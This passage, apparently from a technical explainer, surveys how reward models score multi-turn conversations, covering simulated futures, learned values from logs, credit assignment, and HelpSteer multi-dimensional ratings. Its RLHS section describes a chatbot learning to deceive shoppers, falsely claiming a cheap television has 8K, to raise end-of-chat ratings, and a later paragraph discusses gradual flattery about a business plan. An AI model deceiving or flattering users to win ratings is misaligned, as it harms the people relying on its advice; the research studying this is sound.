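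Developers can keep scoring single replies rather than complete conversations, but judge each reply by the conversations it leads to. For example, a user with a dripping single-lever tap asks for help without saying what kind of tap it is. The assistant has four conversations that start with this request, and the user rates each from 1 to 5.

| | First reply | Second reply | Third reply | Rating |
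|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Asks what kind of tap it is | Explains the right repair | Guesses the size of the spare part | 4 |
| B | Asks what kind of tap it is | Explains the right repair | Says to take the old part to the shop | 5 |
| C | Explains a repair for two-handled taps | Explains the right repair | Guesses the size of the spare part | 2 |
| D | Explains a repair for two-handled taps | Insists on the wrong repair | Guesses the size of the spare part | 1 |

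Conversations that start with the question average 4.5, compared with 1.5 for those that start with repair instructions. A rater who reads only the first reply might well prefer the instructions, because a question doesn't fix anything by itself.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, estimate this kind of average by simulation. For a reply $m$ after history $h$, and a user with goal $g$, they define the reward as

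$$\mathrm{MR}(m \mid h, g) = \mathbb{E}_{f}\big[R^*(h, m, f \mid g)\big],$$

where $f$ is a possible continuation of the conversation and $R^*$ scores the result as a whole. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, plays the user and knows the goal. The score $R^*$ adds a measure of task success, such as whether the final code passes its tests, to an LLM judge's rating of engagement between 0 and 1, and subtracts a length penalty of at most 1. To save compute, the simulation stops after a fixed number of further turns.

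The team trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, with this reward. The table compares the trained model with the original and with the original prompted to ask clarifying questions. The trained model in the table learned from pairs of replies ranked by this reward during training. BLEU measures how closely the edited document matches the wording of the original article.

| | Document editing (BLEU) | Coding (tests passed) | Maths (correct answers) | Interactivity on the three tasks |
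|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% | 46, 22, 44 |
| Prompted to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% | 62, 34, 46 |
| Trained with simulated futures | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% | 92, 52, 60 |

The paper's headline gain of 18.5% in task performance is an average of relative improvements over the better baseline. The absolute gains are modest, at 2 percentage points in coding and 4 in maths. Interactivity rose far more, but the reward already included a judge's rating of something very similar.

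In a comparison on document editing, rewards that considered one to three future turns did better than rewards for the immediate reply, and two turns offered the best balance between benefit and cost. In one coding example, a user asked for a function to split a text file into words. One reply guessed at unstated requirements and wrote the code, while the other asked about them. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the code, and a measure of immediate task success gave both replies zero. When the reward included two or three simulated future turns, the question scored much higher because it led to a correct program.

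Wu and colleagues also had 201 people write documents with one of the three assistants over at least eight turns. Compared with the original model, the trained one raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4%. Ratings of the original model fell later in the conversation, while those of the trained model rose.

The trained model also asks too many questions. On a separate benchmark, it asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%, but it answered only 72% of clear questions directly, down from 90%. One participant in the user study complained about having to repeat information. A simulated user answers every question patiently, so the simulation probably understates how much unnecessary questions annoy people.

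### Learning the value of a reply from logs

Simulation has to run again for every candidate reply, and simulated users may not behave like real ones. Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Policy Optimization*, instead learn the expected outcome from logged conversations. Their method deploys an assistant, records complete conversations and their outcomes, and trains a network on them. If the only reward $R$ arrives after the last of $T$ replies, the label for reply $t$ is

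$$G_t = \gamma^{T-t} R.$$

The discount $\gamma$, set to 0.9, favours faster success. In conversation A, the three replies get the labels 3.24, 3.6 and 4. Across the four conversations, the labels average about 3.6 for the opening question and about 1.2 for the wrong instructions. A network that predicts these labels from the history and the reply approximates a Q-function from reinforcement learning, written $Q^\pi(s,a)$. This is the expected discounted outcome if the assistant gives reply $a$ after history $s$ and then continues with its current policy $\pi$. Because the network learns from outcomes rather than comparisons, its scores have no arbitrary constant, so scores after different histories are comparable.

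The developers then use this network as an ordinary reward model for single replies, and train the policy with GRPO. No simulated user takes part in the training. This isn't short-sighted, because the score already includes the expected future. A standard identity shows why improving single replies in this way improves the whole conversation. With $V^\pi(s)$ as the average of $Q^\pi(s,a)$ over the old policy's replies, a new policy $\pi'$ satisfies

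$$V^{\pi'}(s_1) - V^{\pi}(s_1) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^{t-1}\big(Q^{\pi}(s_t,a_t) - V^{\pi}(s_t)\big)\Big].$$

If the new policy's replies are, on average, at least as good as the old policy's after every history, no term in the sum has a negative expectation, so the new policy can't be worse overall. This guarantee requires an exact $Q^\pi$, which a trained network only approximates. Changing the policy also changes its future behaviour, so the developers deploy it again and fit a new network.

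Jiang and colleagues tested the method on six negotiation tasks, with one copy of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct as the learning agent and another as its partner. They generated 400 conversations in each of four rounds. The single-turn baseline in the table also uses GRPO but sets $\gamma$ to zero, so it counts only the reward that comes right after a reply. The table's values are discounted outcomes on new scenarios.

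| Task | Before training | Single-turn GRPO | Best other multi-turn method | Iterative Policy Optimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling a used item | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Splitting a sum of money | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Dividing books, hats and balls | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Dividing camping supplies | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Agreeing a job offer | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
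| Negotiating a joint project | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The method came first in five of the six tasks, but its lead over single-turn training on the used-item sale was only 0.01. It helped more where the agent had several issues to trade off. In dividing items and negotiating job offers, the trained agents gave up things they valued less for things they valued more, although the reward had no term for this strategy. The discount favours short conversations, and the agents learned to finish sooner, but their deals also improved in all six tasks.

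The learned scores are reliable only for replies similar to those in the logs. If the deployed assistant nearly always opens with repair instructions, the logs contain hardly any evidence about what happens when it opens with a question. Jiang and colleagues suggest varying the assistant's tone and style at random while collecting data, but estimating $Q^\pi$ from a different policy's conversations is more complicated. The first policy also has to succeed often enough for the outcomes to be informative.

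### Feedback after the outcome

The user in conversation A gives it a 4 as the chat ends, then buys the spare part, which may not fit. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that ratings at the end of a chat are predictions of how things will turn out, and that an assistant can raise them by making the user too optimistic.

In the main setting, a chatbot advises a shopper who wants, say, a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot has the full product data and the shopper doesn't. Buying nothing is worth 0, and buying a product that fails the requirement is worth −1. Buying one that meets it is worth the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so at most 1. Suppose the chatbot falsely claims that the cheapest television has 8K, and the shopper becomes 90% sure of it. The shopper then expects the purchase to be worth $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-1) = 0.8$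 and rates the chat on that basis, but the purchase is actually worth −1.

Liang and colleagues therefore simulate the outcome before asking for feedback. A language model plays the shopper and decides what to buy, and the evaluator learns whether the product met the requirement before choosing the better of two interactions. Llama-3.1-70B simulated the outcomes and gave the feedback in the main experiments, which used 10,000 training pairs per task. When the team trained on immediate feedback instead, satisfaction rose throughout training while the real value to the shopper fell below zero.

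Two hundred people then shopped using pre-written replies from two chatbots based on Llama-3-8B. They rated the chat when they made their decision, and again after buyers had learned whether the product met the requirement.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating at the end of the chat (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
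| Value to the shopper | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The ratings at the end of the chat are nearly the same, so a reward model that predicted them perfectly would give the good adviser and the bad one nearly the same score. Shoppers who used the first chatbot did worse on average than if they had bought nothing.

Simulated outcomes are easy to get right in this setting because a table of product data shows whether the television has 8K, but no such table exists for a business plan or a medical decision. Liang and colleagues point out that the outcome model need not be accurate to remove the incentive to deceive, as long as the assistant's words can't influence it. But a wrong simulated outcome still teaches the assistant to give bad advice.

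### Dividing one score among several replies

Developers often have only one rating per conversation but must decide which replies to reinforce. The simplest method gives every reply the same credit. The four tap conversations have an average rating of 3, so ordinary GRPO gives each of A's three replies an advantage of +1 (before any rescaling), even the guess at the part size. Learning from all four conversations reduces this error. The guess appears in A, C and D, with advantages of +1, −1 and −2, for a total of −2. The opening question appears in A and B, for a total of +3.

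This averaging needs more data as conversations get longer. If all $T$ replies contribute independently and equally to the variation in ratings, one reply accounts for $1/T$ of it. That is a third in the tap example and 2% in a conversation with fifty replies.

Another method, used by Arjona-Medina and colleagues, forecasts the final rating after each reply and credits the reply with the change in the forecast. The four conversations give a forecast of 3 at the start and 4.5 after the question. The forecast stays at 4.5 after the right repair, because every conversation that began with the question went on to that repair, and drops to 4 after the guess. The credits are +1.5, 0 and −0.5, which add up to 1, the difference between A's rating and the average.

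When an agent searches for information, its unfinished attempt can be scored directly. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) has a second model answer the question after each search, using only the evidence collected so far, and rewards the search by how much the answer's score changes. If the score starts at 0 and is 0.3, 0.3 and 0.9 after three successive searches, the rewards are 0.3, 0 and 0.6. The second reward may be too low, because the second search could have found a fact that became useful only with the third.

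A learned decomposition assigns each reply a score, with the aim that the scores add up to the conversation's rating. The four ratings determine some differences between replies. Comparing A with B shows that the advice to take the old part to the shop is worth 1 more than the guess, and comparing A with C shows that the question is worth 2 more than the wrong instructions. But adding 1 to the score of every first reply and subtracting 1 from the score of every second reply leaves all the totals unchanged, so the ratings don't determine the replies' absolute scores. The calculation also assumes that a reply is worth the same in every conversation.

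The problem is much harder with real data. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) uses 1,656 recorded video calls between people. The calls average 159 turns, and each has a single rating of how positive the other person felt. OpenAI's o3-mini reads the transcript and the rating, and assigns each of the speaker's utterances a positive, negative or zero share of the rating. For conversation A it might give +2.5, +2.5 and −1. The prompt instructs it to make the shares add up to the rating, but nothing enforces this. A small reward model then learns to predict the shares from the text alone.

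In a second version, o3-mini also receives descriptions of the listener's reactions, such as smiles, nods and tone of voice. Human evaluators judged that both versions produced better conversations than earlier ways of splitting the rating, but the team ran each training procedure only once. The LLM's split is also only an estimate of which utterances mattered, because nobody tested what would have happened if the speaker had said something else.

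Listeners' reactions may supply information that the ratings lack. An earlier method, in *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation* (2024), learned to split each conversation's rating into scores for individual utterances, using the listener's facial expressions as an additional signal. Without the facial expressions, the learned scores hardly differed between utterances that met with a positive expression and those that did not.

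Developers can address faults that show in one reply or its immediate context without dividing the conversation's score among its turns. *Harmonizing Dense and Sparse Signals in Multi-turn RL* (2026), which covers training sales agents, combines a reward for the whole session with fixed rules on each turn's repetition, length and tone. Breaking a rule can cancel the bonus for good style. The session score then doesn't have to reflect that one reply was too long.

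Direct comparison of whole conversations needs no ratings at all. Shani, Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, developed an early version for language models. They define the value of a reply as the probability that the conversation it leads to beats one from a comparison policy. Leaving out the KL penalty, this is

$$Q^{\pi,\pi'}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[P(\text{final conversation} \succ \pi') \mid s, a\big].$$

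The competing conversation starts from the original request, not from the history $s$. Even the best reply to a bad history therefore gets a low value if the whole conversation would usually lose to the competing one.

In the tap example, suppose the comparison policy produces A, B, C and D equally often, the higher-rated conversation always wins, and a tie counts as half a win. A then wins 62.5% of its comparisons and B wins 87.5%, so the opening question has a value of 0.75, the average of the two. The wrong instructions have a value of 0.25. After the right repair in A, the guess lowers the value from 0.75 to 0.625. The table shows the credit each method gives to A's replies. Its last row gives the change in the probability of winning.

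| Method | Question | Right repair | Guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same advantage for all | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Change in the forecast | +1.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Possible split by an LLM | +2.5 | +2.5 | −1 |
| Direct comparison | +0.25 | 0 | −0.125 |

Direct comparison also drops the Bradley-Terry assumption that every conversation has a hidden score. Students might prefer a patient lesson to a quick one, a quick one to a playful one, and a playful one to a patient one, and no set of scores can represent this cycle. The goal of training is a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy. Shani, Lang and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges to such a policy in a simplified setting where it can store a separate value for each situation.

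In the experiments, T5, an older Google model, learned to teach simulated lessons from AI judgments of which of two complete lessons was better. The methods that used whole lessons clearly beat those that judged one turn at a time, and learning from direct comparisons beat using a reward model trained on the same kind of preferences. In a second task, where a car dealer tries to get a high price, learning only from which of two conversations went better worked about as well as learning from the price itself.

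## Labels with several dimensions

An overall preference label records which of two conversations or replies won, but not why. Suppose a parent asks for a bedtime story that explains the tides. Reply A gets the science right, but its plot contradicts itself, because the fisherman drowns on the first page and rows home on the last. Reply B tells a consistent story in which a whale makes the tides by drinking the sea. On a scale from 0 to 4, A might score 4 for correctness and 1 for coherence, and B the reverse.

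If 60 of 100 people prefer reply A to reply B, the Bradley-Terry model scores A higher than B by $\log(0.6/0.4)$, about 0.41, and treats the other 40 choices as noise. But all 100 people may agree on how good the science and the plot are in each reply, and differ only on which matters more at bedtime. The labels would also be the same if those 60 people had chosen A only because it was longer.

A reward model can easily learn the wrong explanation for raters' preferences. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, trained one reward model on English preferences and another on preferences in 13 other languages. When both replies were concise, each model picked a good reply over a flawed one about 85% of the time. When the flawed reply was longer, the English model picked the good one only 60% of the time, and the multilingual model 78%. The raters' guidelines favoured the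 shorter of two otherwise equal replies, so the English model's bias towards longer replies was unintended.

A single preference also reflects a decision about trade-offs that the label doesn't show. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), raters had to put instruction following first, then correctness, then formatting, then clarity. If both stories count as following the request, raters have to prefer A, however bad its plot. A developer who later decides that bedtime stories need good plots can't tell from the labels which story had the better one. With separate scores for correctness and coherence, the developer can change the trade-off without collecting new labels.

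### Five ratings per reply

The best-known labels of this kind come from Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets. Wang, Dong and colleagues, in *HelpSteer2*, collected two replies to each of 10,681 prompts and had people rate every reply from 0 to 4 on five dimensions:

- helpfulness, which is also the overall quality rating
- correctness, which includes completeness
- coherence, which covers clarity, repetition and self-contradiction
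- complexity, from words a child understands to expert language
- verbosity, from as short as possible to long-winded

A higher score is better only for the first three dimensions. In an example from the guidelines, a user asks for ways to prevent and treat eczema, and one reply calls the condition a sign of a tainted body and soul. That reply scores 0 for correctness but 3 for coherence. Another reply, a long list of mostly sound treatments, scores 3 for correctness, 4 for coherence and 4 for verbosity.

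At least three people rated each reply, and two more joined if the helpfulness ratings were more than 2 points apart. The team kept the three ratings that agreed best and discarded about half of all annotations. The table reports agreement as weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The weighting penalises large disagreements more heavily than small ones.

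| Dimension | Agreement at first | Agreement in final data | Mean rating | Correlation with helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.47 | 0.79 | 2.87 | 1 |
| Correctness | 0.47 | 0.79 | 2.96 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.17 | 0.43 | 3.64 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.29 | 0.43 | 1.70 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.34 | 0.55 | 2.00 | 0.06 |

Coherence, the dimension closest to qualities that span many turns, started with by far the lowest agreement. The team had to clarify for raters, among other things, whether coherence should take previous turns into account. The high mean score also contributed to the low agreement figure. When nearly every reply deserves a 4, raters can agree most of the time and still agree only slightly more often than they would by chance.

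Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, the largest reward model trained on these ratings, has one output per dimension. A linear layer turns the network's internal representation of the end of the reply into five numbers, and training minimises their squared distance from the human ratings $s_k$:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{5}\big(r_k(x,y) - s_k\big)^2\Big].$$

Because the ratings have a fixed scale, this loss leaves no free constant $C(x)$. A predicted helpfulness of 3 means "mostly helpful" for any prompt. By contrast, the best Bradley-Terry model in *HelpSteer2-Preference* gave scores between −33.5 and 2.7 on one benchmark, and a reply that scored −15 was equally likely to be the better or the worse of its pair.

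To rank replies, Wang and colleagues added up the five outputs with the weights 0.3, 0.74, 0.46, 0.47 and −0.33, in the order of the table. A dimension's influence on the total depends on both its weight and how much its scores vary. Human ratings of correctness have a standard deviation of 1.27, and those of coherence 0.65. If the model's outputs vary as much, a typical difference in correctness moves the total by 0.94 and one in coherence by 0.30. Coherence then has only about a third of the influence of correctness, although it has more than half the weight.

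With these weights the model scored 92.0% on RewardBench and topped its leaderboard in June 2024. Using the helpfulness output alone lowered the score by 1.0 point, but some of that difference may come from the team having searched for the weights on RewardBench itself. Restricting the search to whole-number weights lowered the score by only 0.2 points, so the result doesn't depend on finely tuned weights.

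### Ratings compared with preferences

Many teams have only preference labels, and it isn't obvious that ratings are worth the extra work. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the raters first scored both replies on the five dimensions, then said which reply was slightly better, better or much better, and explained their choice in writing. Wang and colleagues could then compare ratings and preferences on the same replies, starting from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct each time.

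| Labels used for training | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ratings on all five dimensions | 92.4% |
| Ratings of helpfulness only | 93.0% |
| Preferences, without their strength | 91.5% |
| Preferences, weighted by strength | 92.7% |
| Helpfulness ratings first, then weighted preferences | 93.7% |

To weight a preference by its strength, the team multiplied the usual loss by $m$, which is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better":

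$$L = -\,m\,\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big).$$

A "much better" pair then counts three times as much as a "slightly better" one. With this change, preferences did about as well as ratings. The two also complement each other, since raters showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of the pairs whose replies had equal helpfulness scores.

Here, training on all five dimensions gave a slightly lower score than training on helpfulness alone, even though the team again chose the weights using the benchmark. But RewardBench only tests whether a model picks the better of two replies overall, so it doesn't measure whether the model can identify why that reply is better.

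The written explanations should show which dimensions drive preferences, but the dimensions they mention were hard to count. Wang and colleagues listed keywords for each dimension, such as "accurate" for correctness and "concise" for verbosity, and had a language model classify the explanations. *HelpSteer3-Preference* later applied the same keywords to both datasets.

| Share of explanations that mention | Correctness | Coherence | Verbosity |
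|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3-Preference, keywords | 49.4% | 49.5% | 31.2% |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, keywords, later count | 67.7% | 66.5% | 46.5% |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, keywords, original count | 12.9% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, language model | 61.4% | 30.3% | 23.6% |

The two keyword counts for HelpSteer2-Preference differ widely. The original count covered one explanation per pair and the later one apparently covered all of them, but that can't explain the gap between 3.5% and 66.5%. The language model's figure for correctness supports the later count. Its figure for coherence is less than half the later count, perhaps because the coherence keywords include "list", "format", "direct" and "relevant". A rater who praises a numbered list is counted as mentioning coherence, although the list has little to do with whether the reply contradicts itself.

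So the 49.5% for HelpSteer3-Preference probably overstates how often coherence in the narrow sense decided a comparison. Raters mentioned verbosity in 31.2% of their explanations, even though under the guidelines length should normally decide only between replies that are otherwise tied. Some of them may have meant missing or useful detail, since "detailed" and "thorough" are also on the list.

Explanations did not help as training data either. A model trained to write the full explanation before naming the better reply scored 88.1% on RewardBench, while one trained only to name the better reply scored 90.0%. Wang and colleagues caution that their dataset was small and the explanations had no fixed structure.

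### From several scores to one

Best-of-$n$ selection and reinforcement learning both need the scores combined into a single number. For the story about the tides, a third reply, C, has a mostly consistent plot in which the moon pulls the sea but there is only one high tide a day. It scores 2 for correctness and 3 for coherence. Whether A, B or C wins depends on how the scores are combined.

With fixed weights of 0.6 for correctness and 0.4 for coherence, A wins with 2.8 points. The same weights apply to a tax question and a poem. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) consider this too rigid in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. They argue that safety should count for a lot when a prompt invites a dangerous answer and for very little in a maths exercise.

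Their model, ArmoRM, therefore chooses the weights for each prompt. It starts from an 8-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry reward model, whose parameters stay frozen. A linear layer on top predicts ratings on 19 dimensions, which come from eight datasets. A second small network, called the gating network, reads only the representation of the prompt and returns 19 weights $g_i(x)$, none of them negative, that add up to 1. The score is

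$$R(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\, r'_i(x,y), \qquad r'_i = r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbosity}}.$$

The team subtracted verbosity because most of the 19 dimensions correlated strongly with it. The gating network can't cancel a preference for length itself, since its weights can't be negative. The team set each $\lambda_i$ so that the corrected score no longer correlated with verbosity on UltraFeedback, a dataset rated by GPT-4. If $\lambda_i$ is 0.5, a reply that scores 4 for verbosity loses 2 points, and one that scores 1 loses half a point. The correction is based on an average across replies, so it also penalises a long reply that needed its length.

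The gating network learns its weights from ordinary preference pairs. For a bedtime story, it might put 0.2 on correctness and 0.8 on coherence, so B wins with a score of 3.4. Those weights are debatable, because the parent asked for an explanation as well as a story.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on a version of RewardBench that includes older test sets. The Bradley-Terry model it was built on scored 83.6, and Nemotron, a much larger model with 340 billion parameters, scored 89.3. The gating network can't account for all of the gain over the Bradley-Terry model, because ArmoRM was also trained on the rating datasets and ten preference datasets.

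*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) proposes a different kind of sum. Each dimension has its own Bradley-Terry reward model, and the combined score is

$$u(x,y) = \sum_k \log\sigma\big(r_k(x,y) - r_k^{\text{ref}}(x)\big),$$

where $r_k^{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the score of a reference reply to the same prompt. The subtraction removes the free constant. Under the Bradley-Terry model, $\sigma(r_k - r_k^{\text{ref}})$ is the probability that the reply beats the reference on dimension $k$. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying these probabilities, so $u$ is the logarithm of the chance that the reply beats the reference on every dimension, if the dimensions are independent. It behaves like a logical "and", because a very low score on one dimension makes the product small whatever the others are.

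The table applies all three rules to the stories. The last column uses the ratings as Bradley-Terry scores, with the reference set to 2 on both dimensions.

| | Correctness | Coherence | Fixed weights (0.6 and 0.4) | Weights for this prompt (0.2 and 0.8) | Chance of beating the reference on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 4 | 1 | **2.8** | 1.6 | 0.24 |
| Reply B | 1 | 4 | 2.2 | **3.4** | 0.24 |
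| Reply C | 2 | 3 | 2.4 | 2.8 | **0.37** |

No weighted sum can rank C alone in first place, whether the weights are fixed or depend on the prompt. A wins if correctness gets more than half the weight, and B wins if it gets less. At exactly one half, all three replies score 2.5. The "and" rule ranks C first because raising a low rating adds more to $u$ than raising a high one. Going from 1 to 2 adds 0.62, while going from 3 to 4 adds 0.19.

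It isn't clear how often the choice of formula for combining scores matters in practice. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback* (Williams, 2024) trained separate preference models for principles such as toxicity, factuality and sycophancy, and combined their scores using several formulas. This method, MORLAIF, did better than a single preference model, but the choice of formula made surprisingly little difference. One plausible reason is that the same reply usually scores highest on most dimensions, so every sensible formula ranks it first.

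### Weights from the spread of the ratings

Searching for weights or training a gating network requires preference data. *ENCORE* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives weights from the ratings alone. Its dimensions are ten safety rules, such as not stereotyping people by race or gender. Llama3-70B-Instruct rated both replies in about 70,000 pairs on every rule, and the team measured the entropy $H_k$ of each rule's ratings. Entropy is zero when all ratings are the same and highest when every possible rating is equally common.

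Rules with higher entropy turned out to be worse at identifying the reply that people preferred. The correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.84 on one of the two source datasets and −0.96 on the other. The method therefore gives those rules less weight:

$$w_k = \frac{e^{-H_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-H_j/\tau}}, \qquad \tau = 2.$$

Li and colleagues report that their weights gave better results on RewardBench's safety tasks than equal or random weights did. They also criticise searching for weights on the test benchmark, which the HelpSteer2 team did, because this leaks information about the test into the model.

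The paper's explanation for the correlation is that evenly spread ratings resemble random guessing. That may be true of these ten rules, but it can't be true in general. On a five-level scale, a rule that gives every reply a 4 has zero entropy and would get 2.2 times the weight of a rule whose ratings are spread evenly. Yet it can't distinguish any two replies, while the evenly spread rule might rank them perfectly. HelpSteer2's coherence ratings, which average 3.64, come fairly close to giving every reply a 4. The paper's theorem avoids the problem by assuming that a rule with maximum entropy doesn't rate better replies higher, but evenly spread ratings don't imply this.

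### Dimensions without names

Some preference models use several numbers per reply without deciding in advance what the numbers mean. In a general preference model, each reply gets a vector, and the model compares two vectors directly without first reducing each to a score. With two numbers $(a,b)$ per reply, the simplest form is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(a_1 b_2 - b_1 a_2\big).$$

Swapping the replies changes the sign inside the brackets, so the two probabilities add up to 1. Unlike any weighted sum, this formula can represent the circular preference among patient, quick and playful lessons. If their vectors all have length 1 and point 120 degrees apart, patient beats quick, quick beats playful, and playful beats patient, each with probability $\sigma(0.87)$, about 0.70.

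Nobody knows what $a$ and $b$ stand for, so a developer can't give correctness a little more weight in such a model or tell from the vector alone why a reply lost.

### Whether the names fit

Raters may not keep named dimensions separate. In HelpSteer2, correctness and helpfulness correlate at 0.94, compared with 0.85 in the original HelpSteer dataset, which used weaker models. The two ratings overlap partly because helpfulness is the overall quality rating. Wang and colleagues also suggest that factual accuracy matters more now that nearly all replies are coherent.

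Another possible cause is the halo effect, in which a general impression influences every specific rating. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described it in 1920, after he found that officers' ratings of soldiers' physique, intelligence and character agreed too closely to be separate judgments.

A rough calculation suggests that a halo is at work in HelpSteer2 too. If two raters' helpfulness scores correlate at 0.79, a standard formula predicts that the average of three raters would correlate with the average of three others at

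$$\frac{3 \times 0.79}{1 + 2 \times 0.79} \approx 0.92.$$

Helpfulness and correctness, rated by the same three people, correlate slightly more closely (0.94) than helpfulness would with itself if three new people rated it (an estimated 0.92). Independent errors couldn't produce that, so some of the 0.94 probably comes from raters who made the same misjudgment on both scales. The estimate treats kappa as a correlation, which is only approximately right, but the team had already removed the raters who disagreed most, so the true figure for new raters is probably below 0.92.

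If a halo effect makes correctness and helpfulness nearly the same measurement, multiplying their probabilities to estimate the chance of passing both counts the same uncertainty twice. A reply with a 50% chance on each would get 25%, when the real chance of passing both is close to 50%.

The same label can also mean different things in different datasets. In HelpSteer2, irrelevant information was a fault of correctness. In HelpSteer3-Preference, it became a fault of coherence, as did answering in the wrong language. Under the newer guidelines, a Japanese answer to a Chinese question can lose 4 points for coherence even if it is consistent. Multi-dimensional reward models tend to combine "coherence" scores from several datasets, so they average over different definitions.

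Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested in *Probing Preference Representations* whether reward models contain information about particular dimensions even when they return only one score. Their benchmark, MRMBench, covers the five HelpSteer dimensions plus harmlessness. They froze a reward model and trained a small linear classifier to predict the human label for a reply, such as "coherent" or "incoherent", from the model's internal representation of that reply. The table shows some results for the version with two labels per dimension.

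| Model | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model | 77.1% | 63.2% | 61.8% | 62.8% | 87.6% | 78.3% |
| FsfairX, a reward model based on LLaMA-3 | 83.2% | 66.0% | 69.8% | 68.8% | 90.8% | 79.5% |
| GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B, a general preference model | 90.9% | 71.1% | 72.6% | 69.9% | 91.1% | 82.2% |
| RM-Gemma-2B, a small reward model | 54.5% | 71.7% | 74.5% | 72.5% | 90.9% | 82.2% |

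Reward models usually did better than chat models, so training on single preferences seems to preserve some information about the separate dimensions. ArmoRM relies on this information when it predicts 19 ratings from a frozen Bradley-Terry model. The general preference model in the table had the best average of the models tested, although its dimensions are unnamed. But few models did well on every dimension. RM-Gemma-2B, for example, did well on correctness but hardly better than chance on harmlessness. Huo and colleagues conclude that reward models have difficulty capturing several dimensions at once.

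Some of these scores are probably less informative than they look. Five quite different reward models scored exactly 90.9% on complexity, and three scored exactly 82.2% on verbosity. This would happen if the classifier nearly always predicted the more common label, whichever model it was attached to.

More basically, such a test may not show whether an output measures the quality it is named for. If raters give well-liked replies high coherence scores, a classifier can predict "coherent" by detecting general quality. A better test would use pairs of replies that are equally correct and helpful, and check whether the coherence output still picks the one with fewer contradictions. Even if it does, that would show only that the information is present, and the model's final score might not depend on it.

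### More dimensions with the same scope

Even with no halo effect and full agreement between raters, the coherence label would describe only one reply. In HelpSteer2, 29% of the prompts are conversations with several turns, but raters evaluated only the last reply, as they did in HelpSteer3-Preference.

The number of dimensions in a label is a separate choice from how much of the conversation the label covers. If a network receives the same input for two different conversations, it returns the same scores for both, whether it has one output or nineteen. Annotators who see only isolated replies would have to guess at a dimension such as "consistency over the conversation".

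HelpSteer3-Preference widens the scope a little by requiring raters to check a reply for contradictions, repetition and changes of style relative to all earlier turns. Raters can therefore mark down the seventh reply of the island conversation for the Sunday ferry, but they still don't rate the second reply, where the mistake may lie.

A coherence score with history could even make gradual flattery worse. Suppose an assistant calls a business plan unworkable, then risky, then promising. Each reply looks coherent because it is close to the one before it. If the assistant finally returns to its honest view and says the plan is unworkable, the rater sees a contradiction with the previous turn. A careful rater might excuse it as a justified correction, but the wording of the dimension favors a lower score.

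The earlier turns in these datasets aren't good examples of conversation either. For HelpSteer2, Nvidia kept the users' messages from real chats and had one of its own models fill in the assistant's earlier replies. The model saw all the user's messages, including later ones. It wrote 16 candidates for each reply, and the team ranked them partly by how well they fitted the turns that followed. This ranking had a wider scope than the raters' labels, which covered only the final reply. Some of the finished conversations still contained contradictions or unhelpful replies. Wang and colleagues didn't consider this a serious problem because raters could still judge how the final reply dealt with the situation, which is reasonable for a dataset about final replies.

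A label can cover more of a conversation without having more dimensions. A single rating of the whole ferry conversation can penalise the contradiction, although it won't identify it. Labels can also do both, as with INTERMT's separate criteria for complete conversations. For the business plan, a rater could score, from 0 to 4, how far the assistant's verdict changed without a new argument from the user. This dimension would be non-local because the rater would have to read all twelve rounds to score it.

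## What it costs to judge a whole conversation

Researchers seem to disagree about how much it costs to have people judge whole conversations. Li and colleagues call human comparisons of long conversations "prohibitively expensive" and used synthetic pairs for this reason, but they give no figure. Finch, Finch and Choi (2022), in *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, measured the cost of several kinds of label and found that labels on single replies cost roughly ten times as much as ratings of the whole conversation.

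### Minutes per conversation, seconds per label

Finch and colleagues had 46 students hold 400 conversations with four chatbots. A conversation had about 30 messages, half of them from the chatbot. Annotators from the labelling company Surge then judged the transcripts for about $20 an hour, using four methods:

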